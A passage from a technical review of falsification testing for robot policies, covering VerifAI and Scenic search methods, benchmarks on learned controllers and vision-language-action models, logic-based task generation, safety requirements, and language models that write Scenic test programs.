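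If the monitor gives only a pass or a fail, the surrogate can be a classifier that estimates the probability of failure. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a testing tool, INDAGO, that logs the settings and outcome of each run, fits a classifier to them, and searches for the settings with the highest predicted risk. *DreamTest* replaces the classifier with a world model, a neural network that predicts step by step what the agent will observe and do and whether it will fail. On three tasks, none involving a robot arm, its best version found more distinct new failures than the strongest competitor with the same number of tests: 29% more on a parking task, 22% more on a simulated humanoid, and 79% more on a small self-driving car.

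For robot arms, *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its sampling on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. It tests a Franka Panda and a UR5e in Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator, varying the lighting, the camera angle, and physical properties such as an object's size and friction. Runs near the boundary show a developer how far conditions can change before the robot fails.

Elimelech and colleagues also save simulation time, by reusing parts of earlier runs. Some older falsifiers borrow path-planning algorithms to grow a tree of partial runs, adding a small disturbance at each branch. This suits a rule such as "never touch the hand", which the robot can break partway through a run, but not "the knife eventually reaches the drawer", which a partial run can't settle. In Elimelech and colleagues' tree, each point represents a complete environment and the run it produced. Each step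 changes the environment slightly and resimulates only the part of the run that the change affects. This method outperformed the alternatives in tests on a car that avoids obstacles. For an arm, moving the knife would change the camera images from the first frame, so there might be little to reuse, but changing when the hand appears would leave the start of the run intact.

### How VerifAI drives a Scenic program

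VerifAI, the toolkit that connects Scenic with falsification, includes most of these methods. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced the toolkit with uniform random sampling, Halton sequences, simulated annealing, the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation.

To use it on the knife program, the tester selects a method and replaces each `Range` that the search should control:

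```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
knife = new Knife at (VerifaiRange(-0.7, 0.7), VerifaiRange(-0.15, 0.1), 1), on counter, facing VerifaiRange(0, 360) deg
hand = new Hand at (0, -0.7, 1), with behavior ReachFor(cup, VerifaiRange(2, 12))
```

`'ce'` stands for cross-entropy. VerifAI picks the four numbers, Scenic builds the scene and checks its requirements, the simulator runs the policy, and the monitor computes a score. The tester's code passes that score back to Scenic when it requests the next scene. According to comments in Scenic's source code, the default method is the Halton sequence, so a tester who leaves out the first line gets evenly spread scenes without a guided search.

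VerifAI chooses its values before Scenic draws any others. If the tester left the knife's angle as an ordinary `Range`, the search could not control it. The same position and delay could then give a high score in one run and a low one in the next, so the scores would guide the search less reliably.

About half of the knife program's draws break its `require` line. Scenic rejects these scenes without simulating them, so they have no real score, and it sends VerifAI a placeholder score of 1. The cross-entropy method ignores this value, but for other guided methods the tester should set a suitable one. Otherwise, Bayesian optimisation might predict that the middle of the counter and nearby positions are extremely safe. Writing the x position as `VerifaiOptions([-1, 1]) * VerifaiRange(0.35, 0.7)` avoids the problem, because the search then picks a side and a distance from the centre line, and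 every choice satisfies the requirement.

A tester who suspects a weakness can give the cross-entropy method a non-uniform starting distribution. For example, the search might begin with most knives on the left and move away from there if the scores don't support the suspicion.

Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to search for failures in a simulated self-driving car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. VerifAI varied the positions and angles of all the objects, the broken-down vehicle's colour, and the car's speed and reaction time. In this search, the car's neural network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

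VerifAI stores counterexamples in an error table, with one row for each counterexample and one column for each varied quantity. The tester can look for recurring values, such as orange, or use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the numerical values vary most.

### Parallel runs and several requirements

Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, extended the toolkit to run several simulators at once and tested it on seven traffic scenarios for 30 minutes each. Five simulators completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs as one. The confidence interval for the probability of failure shrank to 44–61% of its former width, roughly as expected, since four times as many samples halve the width. Guided methods may gain a little less from parallel runs, because the search has to choose some scenes before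 it has the results of others.

The same extension handles several requirements with different priorities. The tester ranks them in a rulebook, a diagram in which an arrow from one requirement to another means the first matters more. The tester can leave some pairs unranked. In the knife task, suppose one run scores −0.05 for the hand and 0.03 for the drawer, and another scores 0.10 for the hand and −0.40 for the drawer. If the hand ranks above the drawer, the first run is the more serious counterexample. If the two are unranked, neither run counts as more serious and the search keeps both.

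To choose new scenes, Viswanadha and colleagues treat the buckets of each variable as the arms of a multi-armed bandit. The search samples from the bucket with the highest value of

Q = μ + √(2 ln t / n),

where μ is the share of the bucket's runs that were counterexamples, n is the number of runs in the bucket, and t is the total number of runs. Suppose that after 100 runs, one bucket has had 20 runs with 8 counterexamples, and another has had 4 runs with none. The first gets 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08 and the second 0 + 1.52 = 1.52. The search therefore tries the neglected bucket again, although it has not yet produced a failure. In the traffic scenarios, this method found slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy, but they were more varied.

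Separate requirements helped in a test with five other vehicles at a crossing. The car under test had to stay at least 5 m from each vehicle, measured between their centres, which gave five requirements. With a ranking, the search found runs that broke four requirements at once using one simulator, and all five using five simulators. Without a ranking, it found runs that broke three with one simulator and four with five. Viswanadha and colleagues also tried a single combined requirement that counted a run as a failure only if it broke all five, and the cross-entropy method then found no counterexample. The score for the combined requirement equals the largest of the five margins, so a near miss with four vehicles doesn't lower it while the fifth is still far away.

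### Two early benchmarks

Researchers had developed most of these methods for conventional controllers, and it was unclear how well they would work on neural networks. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, built one of the first public benchmarks to test this. It contains nine industrial control systems, including cruise control, a chemical reactor and a wind turbine, each with its original controller and one or more alternatives trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward).

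The experiments tested four search methods. The falsification tool Breach supplied CMA-ES and a global version of Nelder–Mead, which keeps a small set of points and repeatedly replaces the worst one. S-TaLiRo supplied simulated annealing and SOAR, which restarts its search adaptively. Each method made 30 attempts on each controller, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. For four of the controllers, the table shows how many attempts found a violation.

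| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, original | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned (DDPG) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, original | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Every method failed completely on at least one controller that another method could falsify. The methods differed most on fuel control, where two broke only the learned controller and the other two broke only the original. Nelder–Mead broke the learned fuel controller in about seven simulations on average, while simulated annealing and SOAR found no violation in 30 attempts each.

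A tester who relied on one of these methods could easily have declared an unsafe controller safe. Running two quite different methods reduces this risk but takes more simulation. Some risk remains because none of the four methods found a failure in certain controllers, including another learned fuel controller, and the results don't show whether those controllers were safe or just hard to falsify.

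*Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the earlier work, presented eight tasks for a simulated Franka arm: reaching a point, stacking cubes, putting a peg in a hole, balancing a ball on a tray, catching a ball, pushing a ball into a hole, opening a door, and placing a cloth on a table. The controllers, again trained with reinforcement learning, received the exact state of the arm and the object instead of camera images.

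The project's falsification framework varies the starting position of the object or the target, runs the controller, and scores the result against a requirement written in STL. It can search by random sampling, Nelder–Mead or dual annealing (a variant of simulated annealing that adds local searches). Zhou and colleagues tried each method 30 times on each controller, again with up to 300 simulations per attempt.

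Dual annealing did best overall. Random sampling beat it by one successful attempt on each of the peg and ball-pushing tasks with one type of controller, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Nelder–Mead did poorly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the score has many local minima where it gets stuck, which is plausible for tasks that depend on contact. A global version of Nelder–Mead had been the best method on several of the earlier control systems, so a method's results on cruise control are weak evidence of how it will do on a robot arm.

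The searches also found failures in controllers that had earned high rewards in training. Rewards often count partial progress, such as moving closer to the cube, so a controller can earn a high reward without reliably finishing the task.

### Random scenes for vision-language-action models

VLA models enlarged the search space because the objects, lighting, camera and wording of the instruction can all affect what the robot does. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) took the simplest approach and generated scenes at random.

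Wang and colleagues' generator first picks the objects that the task requires and checks them against a hand-made list of impossible combinations, such as an apple inside a can. It then places each object at a random position and angle, at least 0.15 m from the others. It can also add unrelated objects as distractions, change the brightness, and move the camera slightly. Wang and colleagues generated 18,604 scenes and tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024 in 78,604 runs, using about 586 hours of GPU time.

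The main experiment used 1,000 scenes for each of four tasks, with up to three distracting objects.

| Task | Average success | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 12.8% | 34.4% (RT-1-400k) |
| Move one object near another | 6.0% | 12.7% (OpenVLA-7b) |
| Put one object on another | 1.2% | 2.3% (RT-1-X) |
| Put one object into another | 0.5% | 1.1% (three models tied) |

Models like these fail in almost any scene, so falsifying them doesn't require a clever search. Random generation let Wang and colleagues change one condition at a time and measure its effect, which is much harder with a search that keeps moving towards failures. With four distracting objects instead of none, the average success rate for picking up an object fell from 17.3% to about 8%. The models mostly failed because they didn't find the right object. In one scene, RT-1-X correctly picked up a Pepsi can that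 stood alone, but took a 7 Up can instead when two other cans stood nearby.

To test lighting, Wang and colleagues took the 1,434 runs that had succeeded and repeated each one three times at a random brightness, between one-twentieth and 20 times the normal level. Only 61% of the repeats succeeded. When they moved the camera instead, 34% succeeded. OpenVLA had the highest success rate under the lighting changes, at 78%, perhaps because its vision components were trained on a much wider range of images. Repeating only successful runs overstates the net effect of these changes, because it leaves out failed runs that the same changes might have turned into successes.

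The study also measured how many of the possible positions on the table the target objects had occupied. One hundred scenes covered about 64% of them, and 1,000 covered them all. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that they had tested enough scenes. The evidence is fairly weak, because placing an object at each position once leaves most combinations of position, angle, object and distraction untested.

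### FATE-VLA: learning where a model fails

Newer models succeed more often, which makes a guided search more worthwhile. FATE-VLA, which Kanwal and colleagues used to find scenes where GR00T succeeds less often, uses a surrogate model and prioritizes scenes unlike those already tested. Each search runs 200 scenes, each with one of seven objects placed at some position and angle within an area of 0.45 by 0.40 m.

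The search begins with adaptive random testing, which doesn't use a surrogate. It generates random candidate scenes, measures how far each one is from the nearest scene already tested, and runs the candidate with the largest distance. Once the results include at least one success and one failure, the search fits a random forest to them as its surrogate and refits it after every run. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, here 150, each of which predicts the outcome through a series of yes-or-no questions about the object, its position and its angle.

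Kanwal and colleagues tried two ways of using the predictions. One of them, the sorting method, ranks the candidates from most to least distant and runs the first one that the forest predicts will fail. If the forest predicts no failures, the method runs the most distant candidate.

The weighted method generates some candidates near known failures and others elsewhere, and gives each a score:

score = α × (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance).

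The search rescales the distances so that the nearest candidate gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. The weight α changes during the search according to

α = min(0.85, i/N),

where i is the number of the current test and N is the total. Early on, α is small and distance counts most. With 200 tests, α reaches its maximum of 0.85 at test 170, after which distance still has a weight of 0.15.

Suppose candidate A has a predicted failure probability of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, because it resembles a scene that has already failed. Candidate B has a probability of 0.6 and a distance of 0.7. At test 100, α is 0.5, and the scores are

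A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50
B: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65

so the search runs B. At test 180, α is 0.85, and the scores are

A: 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71
B: 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.615

so it runs A. The order switches at about test 143.

The distance depends on how the tester turns a scene into numbers. The features need comparable scales. Two positions in the test area are at most about 0.6 m apart, so if the angle were in degrees, a difference of one degree would outweigh any difference in position. Object types have no natural order, so numbering them from one to seven would make a can "closer" to a bottle than to a sponge only because of their order in the list.

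### What FATE-VLA found

Kanwal and colleagues repeated each search ten times on four models. The table gives the median share of scenes that failed.

| Model | Random | Distance only | Sorting method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

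For GR00T, the sorting method found about 131 failures in 200 runs, compared with 71 for random sampling. Choosing distant scenes without a surrogate raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points for any model, so almost all of the gain came from predicting failures. A single decision tree was enough to raise GR00T's failure rate to 64.8%, so the failures must follow a fairly simple pattern of object, position and angle.

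OpenVLA failed about 95% of the time regardless of the method, close to the 94% failure rate for picking up objects in VLATest's random scenes. When a model fails this often, a guided search can find almost no more failures than random sampling.

The methods that found more failures didn't always find more kinds of failure. With random sampling on GR00T, the failures involved 95.7% of the objects (the median over the ten searches). The sorting method found nearly twice as many failures, but they involved only 84.8% of the objects, which suggests that it repeatedly selected objects that GR00T handled badly. The weighted method's failures involved 97.1% of the objects, and its failure rate was only 2.5 points lower than the sorting method's. The weighted method is probably the better choice for a developer who wants to repair a model, since another failure with the same object adds little information.

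The failures also covered more of the table. For GR00T, 83.0% of positions had at least one failure with the sorting method, compared with 78.2% under random sampling. The increase is modest given that the sorting method found almost twice as many failures, and some increase would be likely even if the search had picked the extra failures without regard to position.

The study covers one task, picking up an object, and seven objects, all in simulation. The search didn't vary the lighting, the camera or the instruction's wording, although VLATest had shown that lighting and camera matter a great deal. FATE-VLA doesn't use a scenario language. Its generator places one object in a rectangle, so adding a drawer or a person reaching across the table would require new code for the generator and for the forest's features.

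The pass-or-fail score is probably the most serious limit when testing well-trained robots. It doesn't distinguish near misses from clear successes, and the forest can't start learning until the search has found a failure. With GR00T this takes only a few runs, but if a policy failed in one scene out of 1,000, 200 random scenes would have about an 82% chance of containing no failure. FATE-VLA would then spend the whole search choosing distant scenes, which did hardly better than random sampling. A margin such as the height of the lift would help guide the search from the first run.

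## Generating tasks as well as scenes for general-purpose robots

FATE-VLA moved seven objects around a table, but the instruction was always to pick one up. A robot meant to follow any instruction needs tests on many tasks, but pairing random instructions with random scenes doesn't work. For example, "Open the microwave" makes no sense if the door is already open, and a checker that measures only the door's final angle would pass a robot that never moved.

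Each test therefore needs a task, a scene in which the task is possible, and a requirement that fits both. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a design in which the scene builder and the verifier use the same task specification, so the two can't become inconsistent.

Li and colleagues' method generates tasks and scenes in two layers. The first uses plain facts such as "the door is open", without any physics, to produce pairs of a task and a starting state. The second sets up each pair in a simulator and searches for exact starting positions from which the robot fails.

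### Modelling what each action needs and changes

The first layer uses the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change a world. A situation is the history of all actions since the start. Some facts never change (the microwave has a door), while others depend on the situation (the door is open). For each action, the tester specifies when it is possible and what it changes. The kitchen example has four objects (bread, a plate, a microwave and a table) and four actions.

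| Action | Possible only if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open X | X has a door, is closed and isn't running | X is open |
| Close X | X has a door, is open and isn't running | X is closed |
| Put X in or on Y | X can go there and isn't there yet; Y, and anything X is now inside, is open if it has a door | X is at Y and has left its old place |
| Turn on X | X is a closed microwave; everything inside is heatable and something inside needs heating | X is running |

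A fact is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was true before and the action doesn't make it false. So the tester doesn't have to state that opening the microwave leaves the bread on the plate.

The model can also derive facts. For example, if bread is on a plate and the plate is in the microwave, the bread is in the microwave too. "Turn on" then becomes possible as soon as the door is closed.

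A task is a small program made of actions, conditions and choices, such as "if the door is closed, open it". No algorithm can settle every question in this logic, so Li and colleagues limit the numbers of objects, actions and steps to ensure that the check always finishes.

### Working backwards from the last step

The tool checks whether a task is possible by working backward from the last step to the conditions that must hold at the start.

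For example, the task "open the microwave, then close it" is possible only if the microwave starts out closed and idle. Opening requires a closed door, and closing requires an open door and an idle microwave. The first step opens the door but doesn't stop a running microwave, so the microwave must already be idle.

The tool drops the task "open the microwave, then open it" because no starting state makes it possible. The second step requires a closed door, but the first always leaves it open.

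The result of this reasoning is called the weakest precondition (WP), the least that must be true at the start. For a condition φ that has to hold after action a,

WP(φ, a) = "a is possible" and "φ will hold after a",

where the tool rewrites the second part in terms of the facts before a. For two actions in a row, it applies the rule twice, starting with the second action:

WP(φ, a then b) = WP(WP(φ, b), a).

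The same reasoning applies to "put the plate in the microwave, close it and turn it on". At the start, the door must be open, the plate on the table, and the bread either on the plate or in the microwave. The example has 12 possible starting states: three places for the bread, two for the plate, and an open or closed door. Only two of the 12 allow this task, so a generator that picked the starting state at random would produce an impossible test five times out of six.

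### Choosing which combinations to run

Even the valid combinations soon become too numerous to run. The tool reduces their number with k-way combinatorial testing, which requires every possible combination of k values to appear in at least one test.

If the only action is "put", each test consists of an object, its starting place and its destination, and there are eight valid tests. In six, the robot moves the bread from one of the plate, the microwave and the table to another. In the other two, it moves the plate from the table to the microwave or back.

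For 1-way coverage, each value has to appear at least once, and three tests are enough: moving bread from the microwave to the plate, the plate from the table to the microwave, and bread from the plate to the table. For 2-way coverage, every possible pair of values has to appear together, which takes six tests. These six leave out moving the bread from the table to the microwave and back, because the plate already makes both trips and other tests move the bread to and from each place. A robot that failed only when carrying bread from the table to the microwave could therefore pass all six.

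Li and colleagues extended the model to eight objects and counted the tasks at several depths. Depth is the maximum number of grammar rules the tool may apply to build a task. A single "put" takes three rules, one for the action and one for each of its two objects.

| | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed tasks | 27 | 63 | 583 | 4,279 |
| Achievable tasks | 25 | 25 | 277 | 345 |
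| Task-and-start pairs | 25 | 25 | 523 | 773 |
| Tests for 1-way coverage | 9 | 9 | 23 | 26 |
| Tests for 2-way coverage | 25 | 25 | 171 | 224 |
| Tests for 3-way coverage | 25 | 25 | 407 | 637 |

At depth 10, only 345 of the 4,279 well-formed tasks (8.1%) were achievable from any starting state. Without the filter, about 11 in 12 tasks would have been impossible, and a tester would have recorded each of them as a robot failure. Selecting tests for 2-way coverage then cuts the 773 pairs to 224, while 3-way coverage removes far fewer.

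### Turning the task into a requirement

The model predicts which facts should be true after each step, so the tool can derive the requirement automatically, as a formula in signal temporal logic (STL). Suppose the task is "put the bread in the microwave, then close it", the door starts open, and the bread and plate are on the table. If each action may take up to 30 seconds, the formula is

F[0,30](A and F[0,30] B).

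A means that the bread is in the microwave, the plate is on the table, the door is open and the microwave is off. B is the same except that the door is closed. The second "eventually" is nested inside the first, so its 30 seconds begin at a moment when A holds, and the robot can't satisfy the formula by closing the door first.

The tester also has to connect each fact to something the simulator measures. In Li and colleagues' examples, a door is open if its angle exceeds 80 degrees, a cupboard door is closed if its angle is below 11 degrees, and one object is on another if their surfaces are at most 1 cm apart.

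Such thresholds can pass a failed run or fail a successful one. Bread that the gripper holds 5 mm above a plate would count as being on the plate. Bread lying on a thin plate may also be within 1 cm of the table, so the monitor would count it as being on both. The robot would then fail despite doing the task correctly, because the formula includes facts that should be false as well as those that should be true, and it requires that the bread not be directly on the table. It makes sense to try the thresholds on a few runs known to be good.

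Covering every modelled fact also helps catch unwanted side effects. If the robot opens the microwave but sweeps the plate off the table, the run fails because the plate is in the wrong place.

The formula also enforces the order of the steps, even where the order doesn't matter. The tester can list alternative orders, which the tool joins with "or", but three independent steps have six possible orders and five have 120. The checks that Valle and colleagues generate with MANGO can mark steps as unordered. But MANGO depends on its language models checking each other's output. When a single model did each stage alone, the simulator could run only 11% of the checks for LIBERO and 1% of those for the humanoid, compared with 79% and 93% for the full system. Deriving the formula from a formal task avoids this problem if someone has written a correct model of the kitchen.

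"The bread is on the table" does not specify the bread's exact position, so once the formula is in place, the second layer uses an optimiser to search for the starting position that gives the lowest robustness.

The formula mixes degrees with metres, so it is prone to the scale problem. A door stuck at 40 degrees has a margin of −40, while bread that misses the plate by 10 cm has a margin of about −0.1. Unless the tester rescales the margins, the door will dominate the score whenever it is in the wrong position. In successful runs, the location facts will dominate instead, because their margin cannot exceed 0.01.

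### What the tests on GR00T found

Li and colleagues tested Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, which controlled a simulated humanoid in the RoboCasa kitchen environment. They considered the technology too immature for long tasks, so they set the depth to 4, which allows little more than one action. They ran all 25 task-and-start pairs, with up to five scenarios for each.

The search found a counterexample for 22 of the 25 pairs, each in a single iteration. In one, GR00T failed to pick up an apple it was supposed to put in a drawer. In another, it failed to open a microwave.

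These results hardly test the search, because an optimiser that finds a failure on its first attempt has had no earlier scores to use. The study doesn't compare the search with random starting positions, which would probably have done about as well. According to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025), the model succeeded in 47.5% of RoboCasa runs after training on 30 demonstrations per task. At that rate, five random runs would include at least one failure 97.6% of the time.

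GR00T also did worse here than the 47.5% success rate would suggest, since at that rate about 13 of the 25 pairs should have failed on the first run. A lack of training on these tasks could explain much of the difference, but Li and colleagues don't report whether they trained the model on them beforehand. Strict thresholds could also have contributed.

The robot tests provide little evidence about the filter either. At depth 4 it removed only two of 27 tasks. It was most useful at depths 8 and 10, where the researchers counted tasks but didn't run the robot.

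Newer policies still fail often enough that testing from random starting positions finds failures on most tasks. *Decoupling Intention from Trajectory* (2026) compared methods on 24 tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid, and the best one had an average success rate of 62.6%. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) lists official success rates of 35–70% for GR00T N1.7 on six tasks in which the robot puts something away and closes the door or drawer. When the researchers trained and tested the same type of policy themselves, it succeeded 6–42% of the time. Even at a 70% success rate, five random runs have an 83% chance of including at least one failure.

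A guided search for failures becomes useful when a policy is good at a task. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports an official re-evaluation of one policy on 50 RoboCasa tasks, with 30 runs each. The policy moved an object from the sink to the counter in 29 of 30 runs. At that rate, five random runs of the task would include no failures about 84% of the time. The policy failed every run of fetching toasted bread and arranging tea, so any starting position would reveal a failure on those tasks.

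The nested formula gives one score for the whole task. When a policy fails nearly every long task, knowing how far it got is more useful, and a tester can find this out by scoring shorter versions of the formula on the same run. In the bread example, scoring F[0,30] A alone shows whether the robot got the bread into the microwave before it failed to close the door.

### The cost of writing the model

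The eight-object model took manageable effort, but a list of which objects can go in or on which others grows with the square of the number of objects. Eight objects form 56 ordered pairs. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, uses 2,964 types of object, which would form nearly 8.8 million pairs.

BEHAVIOR-1K avoids most of this work by leaving out the actions. Its developers crowdsourced the starting and goal conditions of each activity in a simple logical language. As *BEHAVIOR* (2021) explains, this language describes only states, and the physics simulator determines what actions do. This makes tasks much easier to write, but without action rules to work backwards from, the tester needs another way to establish that a task is possible. The tester has the same problem when a vision-language model proposes the tasks for a scene, as in *SimFoundry* (2026).

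Writing rules about properties instead of individual objects reduces the work, because one rule, such as "anything microwavable can go in a microwave", covers every suitable object. For their safety benchmark, Huang and colleagues catalogued 262 kinds of object and fixture, using 60 properties such as "fragile" and "microwavable". The catalogue has 1,569 links between kinds and properties, or about six properties per kind. Some links came from the simulator's own data and some from fixed common-sense rules. The researchers added others using a language model and checked them.

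Mistakes in the model are harder to deal with. In the published kitchen example, no action or event stops the microwave, and the robot can't open it while it's running. The filter therefore rejects "turn on the microwave, then open it", along with any request to heat the bread and take it out. A rule that is too loose lets through impossible tasks, which a developer can see fail, but a rule that is too strict removes tests and causes no visible failure. It's worth reading a sample of the rejected tasks before relying on the filter.

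The model also does not represent size, so it allows any plate to go into any microwave. "Achievable" therefore means only that the task is logically possible. The tester still has to check that the plate fits and that the robot can reach it.

### Adding safety rules

The derived requirement measures whether the robot completes the task, and it detects harm only incidentally. It checks the modelled facts once after each step and does not restrict what happens between checks, so a robot that swept a knife past someone's hand on the way to the drawer would pass.

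The simplest remedy is to add an "always" rule to the task formula. *Video2STL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to write requirements from demonstrations, and one of its formulas requires that the object eventually reach its goal and that it always stay on its supporting surface. The full requirement for the knife task already includes an "always" rule for the distance between the blade and the hand.

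*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds safety rules into the language that defines its tasks. Each definition contains a goal, safety constraints that apply at every time step, and distributions for starting positions and the paths of anything that moves. A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without breaking a constraint. The benchmark includes 462 combinations of a human hand and an object it holds. On tasks that required avoiding such a hand, GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 50–55% of runs.

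Most failures on such tasks may be harmless. At the hardest level, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and another 10.0% ended in a collision, so about four in five failures involved no collision. A search on the combined requirement would therefore mostly return unfinished tasks, which is another reason to search on the safety rule separately.

A generator that produces hundreds of tasks must also determine which safety rules apply to each. Rules based on object properties help here too, because a rule about sharp objects would automatically apply to every task that involves a knife.

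Some conditions that now determine whether an action is possible would have to become safety rules. In the kitchen model, "turn on" is possible only if everything in the microwave is heatable. The tool therefore treats turning it on with a metal spoon inside as impossible and never generates that test, although a real robot could easily press the button. The tester should remove this condition from the action and add a safety rule that everything inside must be heatable whenever the microwave is running. The tool could then generate tasks that the robot is able to carry out but should refuse.

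Cui and colleagues tested refusals separately by giving two models a picture and an instruction and asking whether the action was safe. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56% and 36%, respectively. No robot moved in these tests, so they don't show what a policy would do with the same instructions.

Generated scenes must also include people. GenPHRI, a system covered in *Towards Agentic Robots*, generates a person, a scene and an assistive task together, and checks that the positions and movements are physically possible and free of collisions. A generated scene may still break a safety rule from the start, for example if the hand is already resting beside the knife. Peng and colleagues don't count a violation against the policy if it occurs before the robot touches any object relevant to the task. For the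 knife rule, discarding scenes that start in violation would be safer, because a robot can endanger a hand before it touches anything.

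## Using language models to write scenario programs

The knife program is 16 lines long, but writing it requires knowing Scenic's syntax, its default object sizes and which way each axis points. Many people who could describe a useful kitchen test know none of this. A language model can translate their description into a program. (Language models can also pick the numerical inputs for each test, but that is a form of search.) Most research on such translation is about driving, so nearly all measured error rates are for programs that run in CARLA, a driving simulator.

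### From a description to a program

Suppose a tester asks for a test in which the robot puts a knife from the counter into the drawer while a person reaches across for a cup. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou et al., 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail in scenarios. A functional scenario is described in words, an abstract one puts that description into machine-readable form, a logical one adds a range for each quantity, and a concrete one fixes every value. The tester's request is a functional scenario and a Scenic program is a logical one, so a language model that turns the request into a program has to choose ranges the tester never mentioned, such as the range of times at which the person might start reaching.

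People also leave out conditions that seem obvious to them. *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (Miceli-Barone, Lascarides and Innes, 2023) gives the example of a car that overtakes the one in front. Someone asking for this scenario probably doesn't mean at a crossroads, but a program that doesn't specify the location may sample a crossroads.

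Scenic is rarely used, so language models have seen few programs written in it and usually fail to write one unless the prompt teaches them the language. In *ScenicRules*, the prompt starts with an overview of Scenic and the usual parts of a program: the map, the ranges, the starting positions, the behaviours and the agents. It then lists the main syntax for each part, gives a few descriptions paired with finished programs, and ends with the new description.

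Examples help more if they resemble the request, so many systems retrieve similar ones from a collection. A small neural network converts each stored description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar descriptions get similar lists. The system converts the new request in the same way, then adds to the prompt the programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. For the knife test, it might find a program in which a person reaches for a bowl.

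Some systems also prompt the language model for an intermediate plan in numbered steps, such as "place the counter and drawer" and "make the hand wait, then move to the cup". They then use a second prompt to generate code that follows the steps.

The system then compiles the program, samples a scene and starts the simulator. If any of these steps fails, it adds the error message to the conversation and asks for a corrected program. Miceli-Barone and colleagues allowed five attempts before a person had to step in. Once a program ran, the user watched several simulations and could ask for changes in ordinary English, such as removing an extra car.

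### Three kinds of error

Some programs don't compile. The language model may use a behaviour that the library doesn't have, or write `Knife on counter` without `new`, which was correct in Scenic 2 but is an error in Scenic 3. The error message usually points to the faulty line, so these mistakes are the easiest to repair automatically. A wrong name inside a behaviour can go unnoticed for longer, because Scenic, like Python, looks up the name only when the simulation reaches that line.

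Other programs compile but produce no valid scene. For example, a language model might place the knife at random and then add `require knife.position.x == 0.5`. A random draw will practically never land on exactly 0.5, so Scenic runs out of attempts. The cause can be hard to find when several requirements are each reasonable but too strict together.

The most troublesome programs run normally but don't describe the scene the tester asked for. Suppose the tester adds that the knife lies to the left of the cup. The person and the robot face each other across the counter, so the person's left is the robot's right. The tester means the person's left, so that the robot has to carry the knife past the hand to reach the drawer on the person's right. If the language model uses the robot's left, it writes `Range(0.35, 0.7)` for the knife's x position instead of `Range(-0.7, -0.35)`.

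The program compiles and every scene is valid. In the simulation, a person reaches for a cup while a robot puts a knife in a drawer, as the tester described. But the knife starts on the same side as the drawer, so the runs rarely include the situation that worried the tester.

The language model can get timing wrong in the same way. If it takes "while" to mean that both actions start together, it sets the hand's delay to zero. The hand then arrives at the cup after about 1.1 seconds, probably before the robot has lifted the knife, and stays there. Every run therefore tests how the robot avoids a resting hand instead of how it reacts to a moving one.

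### Early results from driving

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found only 32 Scenic programs with English descriptions. They used 16 as examples and 16 as tests, and about 12 of the examples fit into each GPT-4 prompt. The first program was correct in five of the 16 tests. Repair from error messages fixed one more, and a comment from the user fixed another two, for a total of eight (50%). Further attempts didn't help. The system often produced programs that ran, but those that were wrong at first tended to stay wrong on details such as which way a pedestrian was walking.

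The user was one of the researchers, who could read Scenic and give hints about the code. Someone without that knowledge might have got fewer programs to work.

Two systems from 2024 used more elaborate methods. One of them, ScenicNL, turned Californian reports of self-driving car accidents into Scenic programs. It had the language model compare several lines of reasoning. To retrieve material, it had the model draft a hypothetical answer, then searched for text similar to the draft. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues write in *David vs. Goliath* (2025) that ScenicNL's developers reported correct syntax in 90% of the programs, and that the system is now hard to reproduce because it relies on outdated software interfaces.

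ChatScene, the other system, splits a description into default settings, behaviours, road geometry and starting positions, retrieves a code snippet for each instead of a whole program, and joins the snippets into a program. When Bauerfeind and colleagues reused 40 of ChatScene's published programs, they found that the code often didn't match its description. They corrected the mismatches by hand and updated the code from Scenic 2 to the current syntax. Retrieving examples from an uncorrected collection risks leading the language model to repeat the same mistakes.

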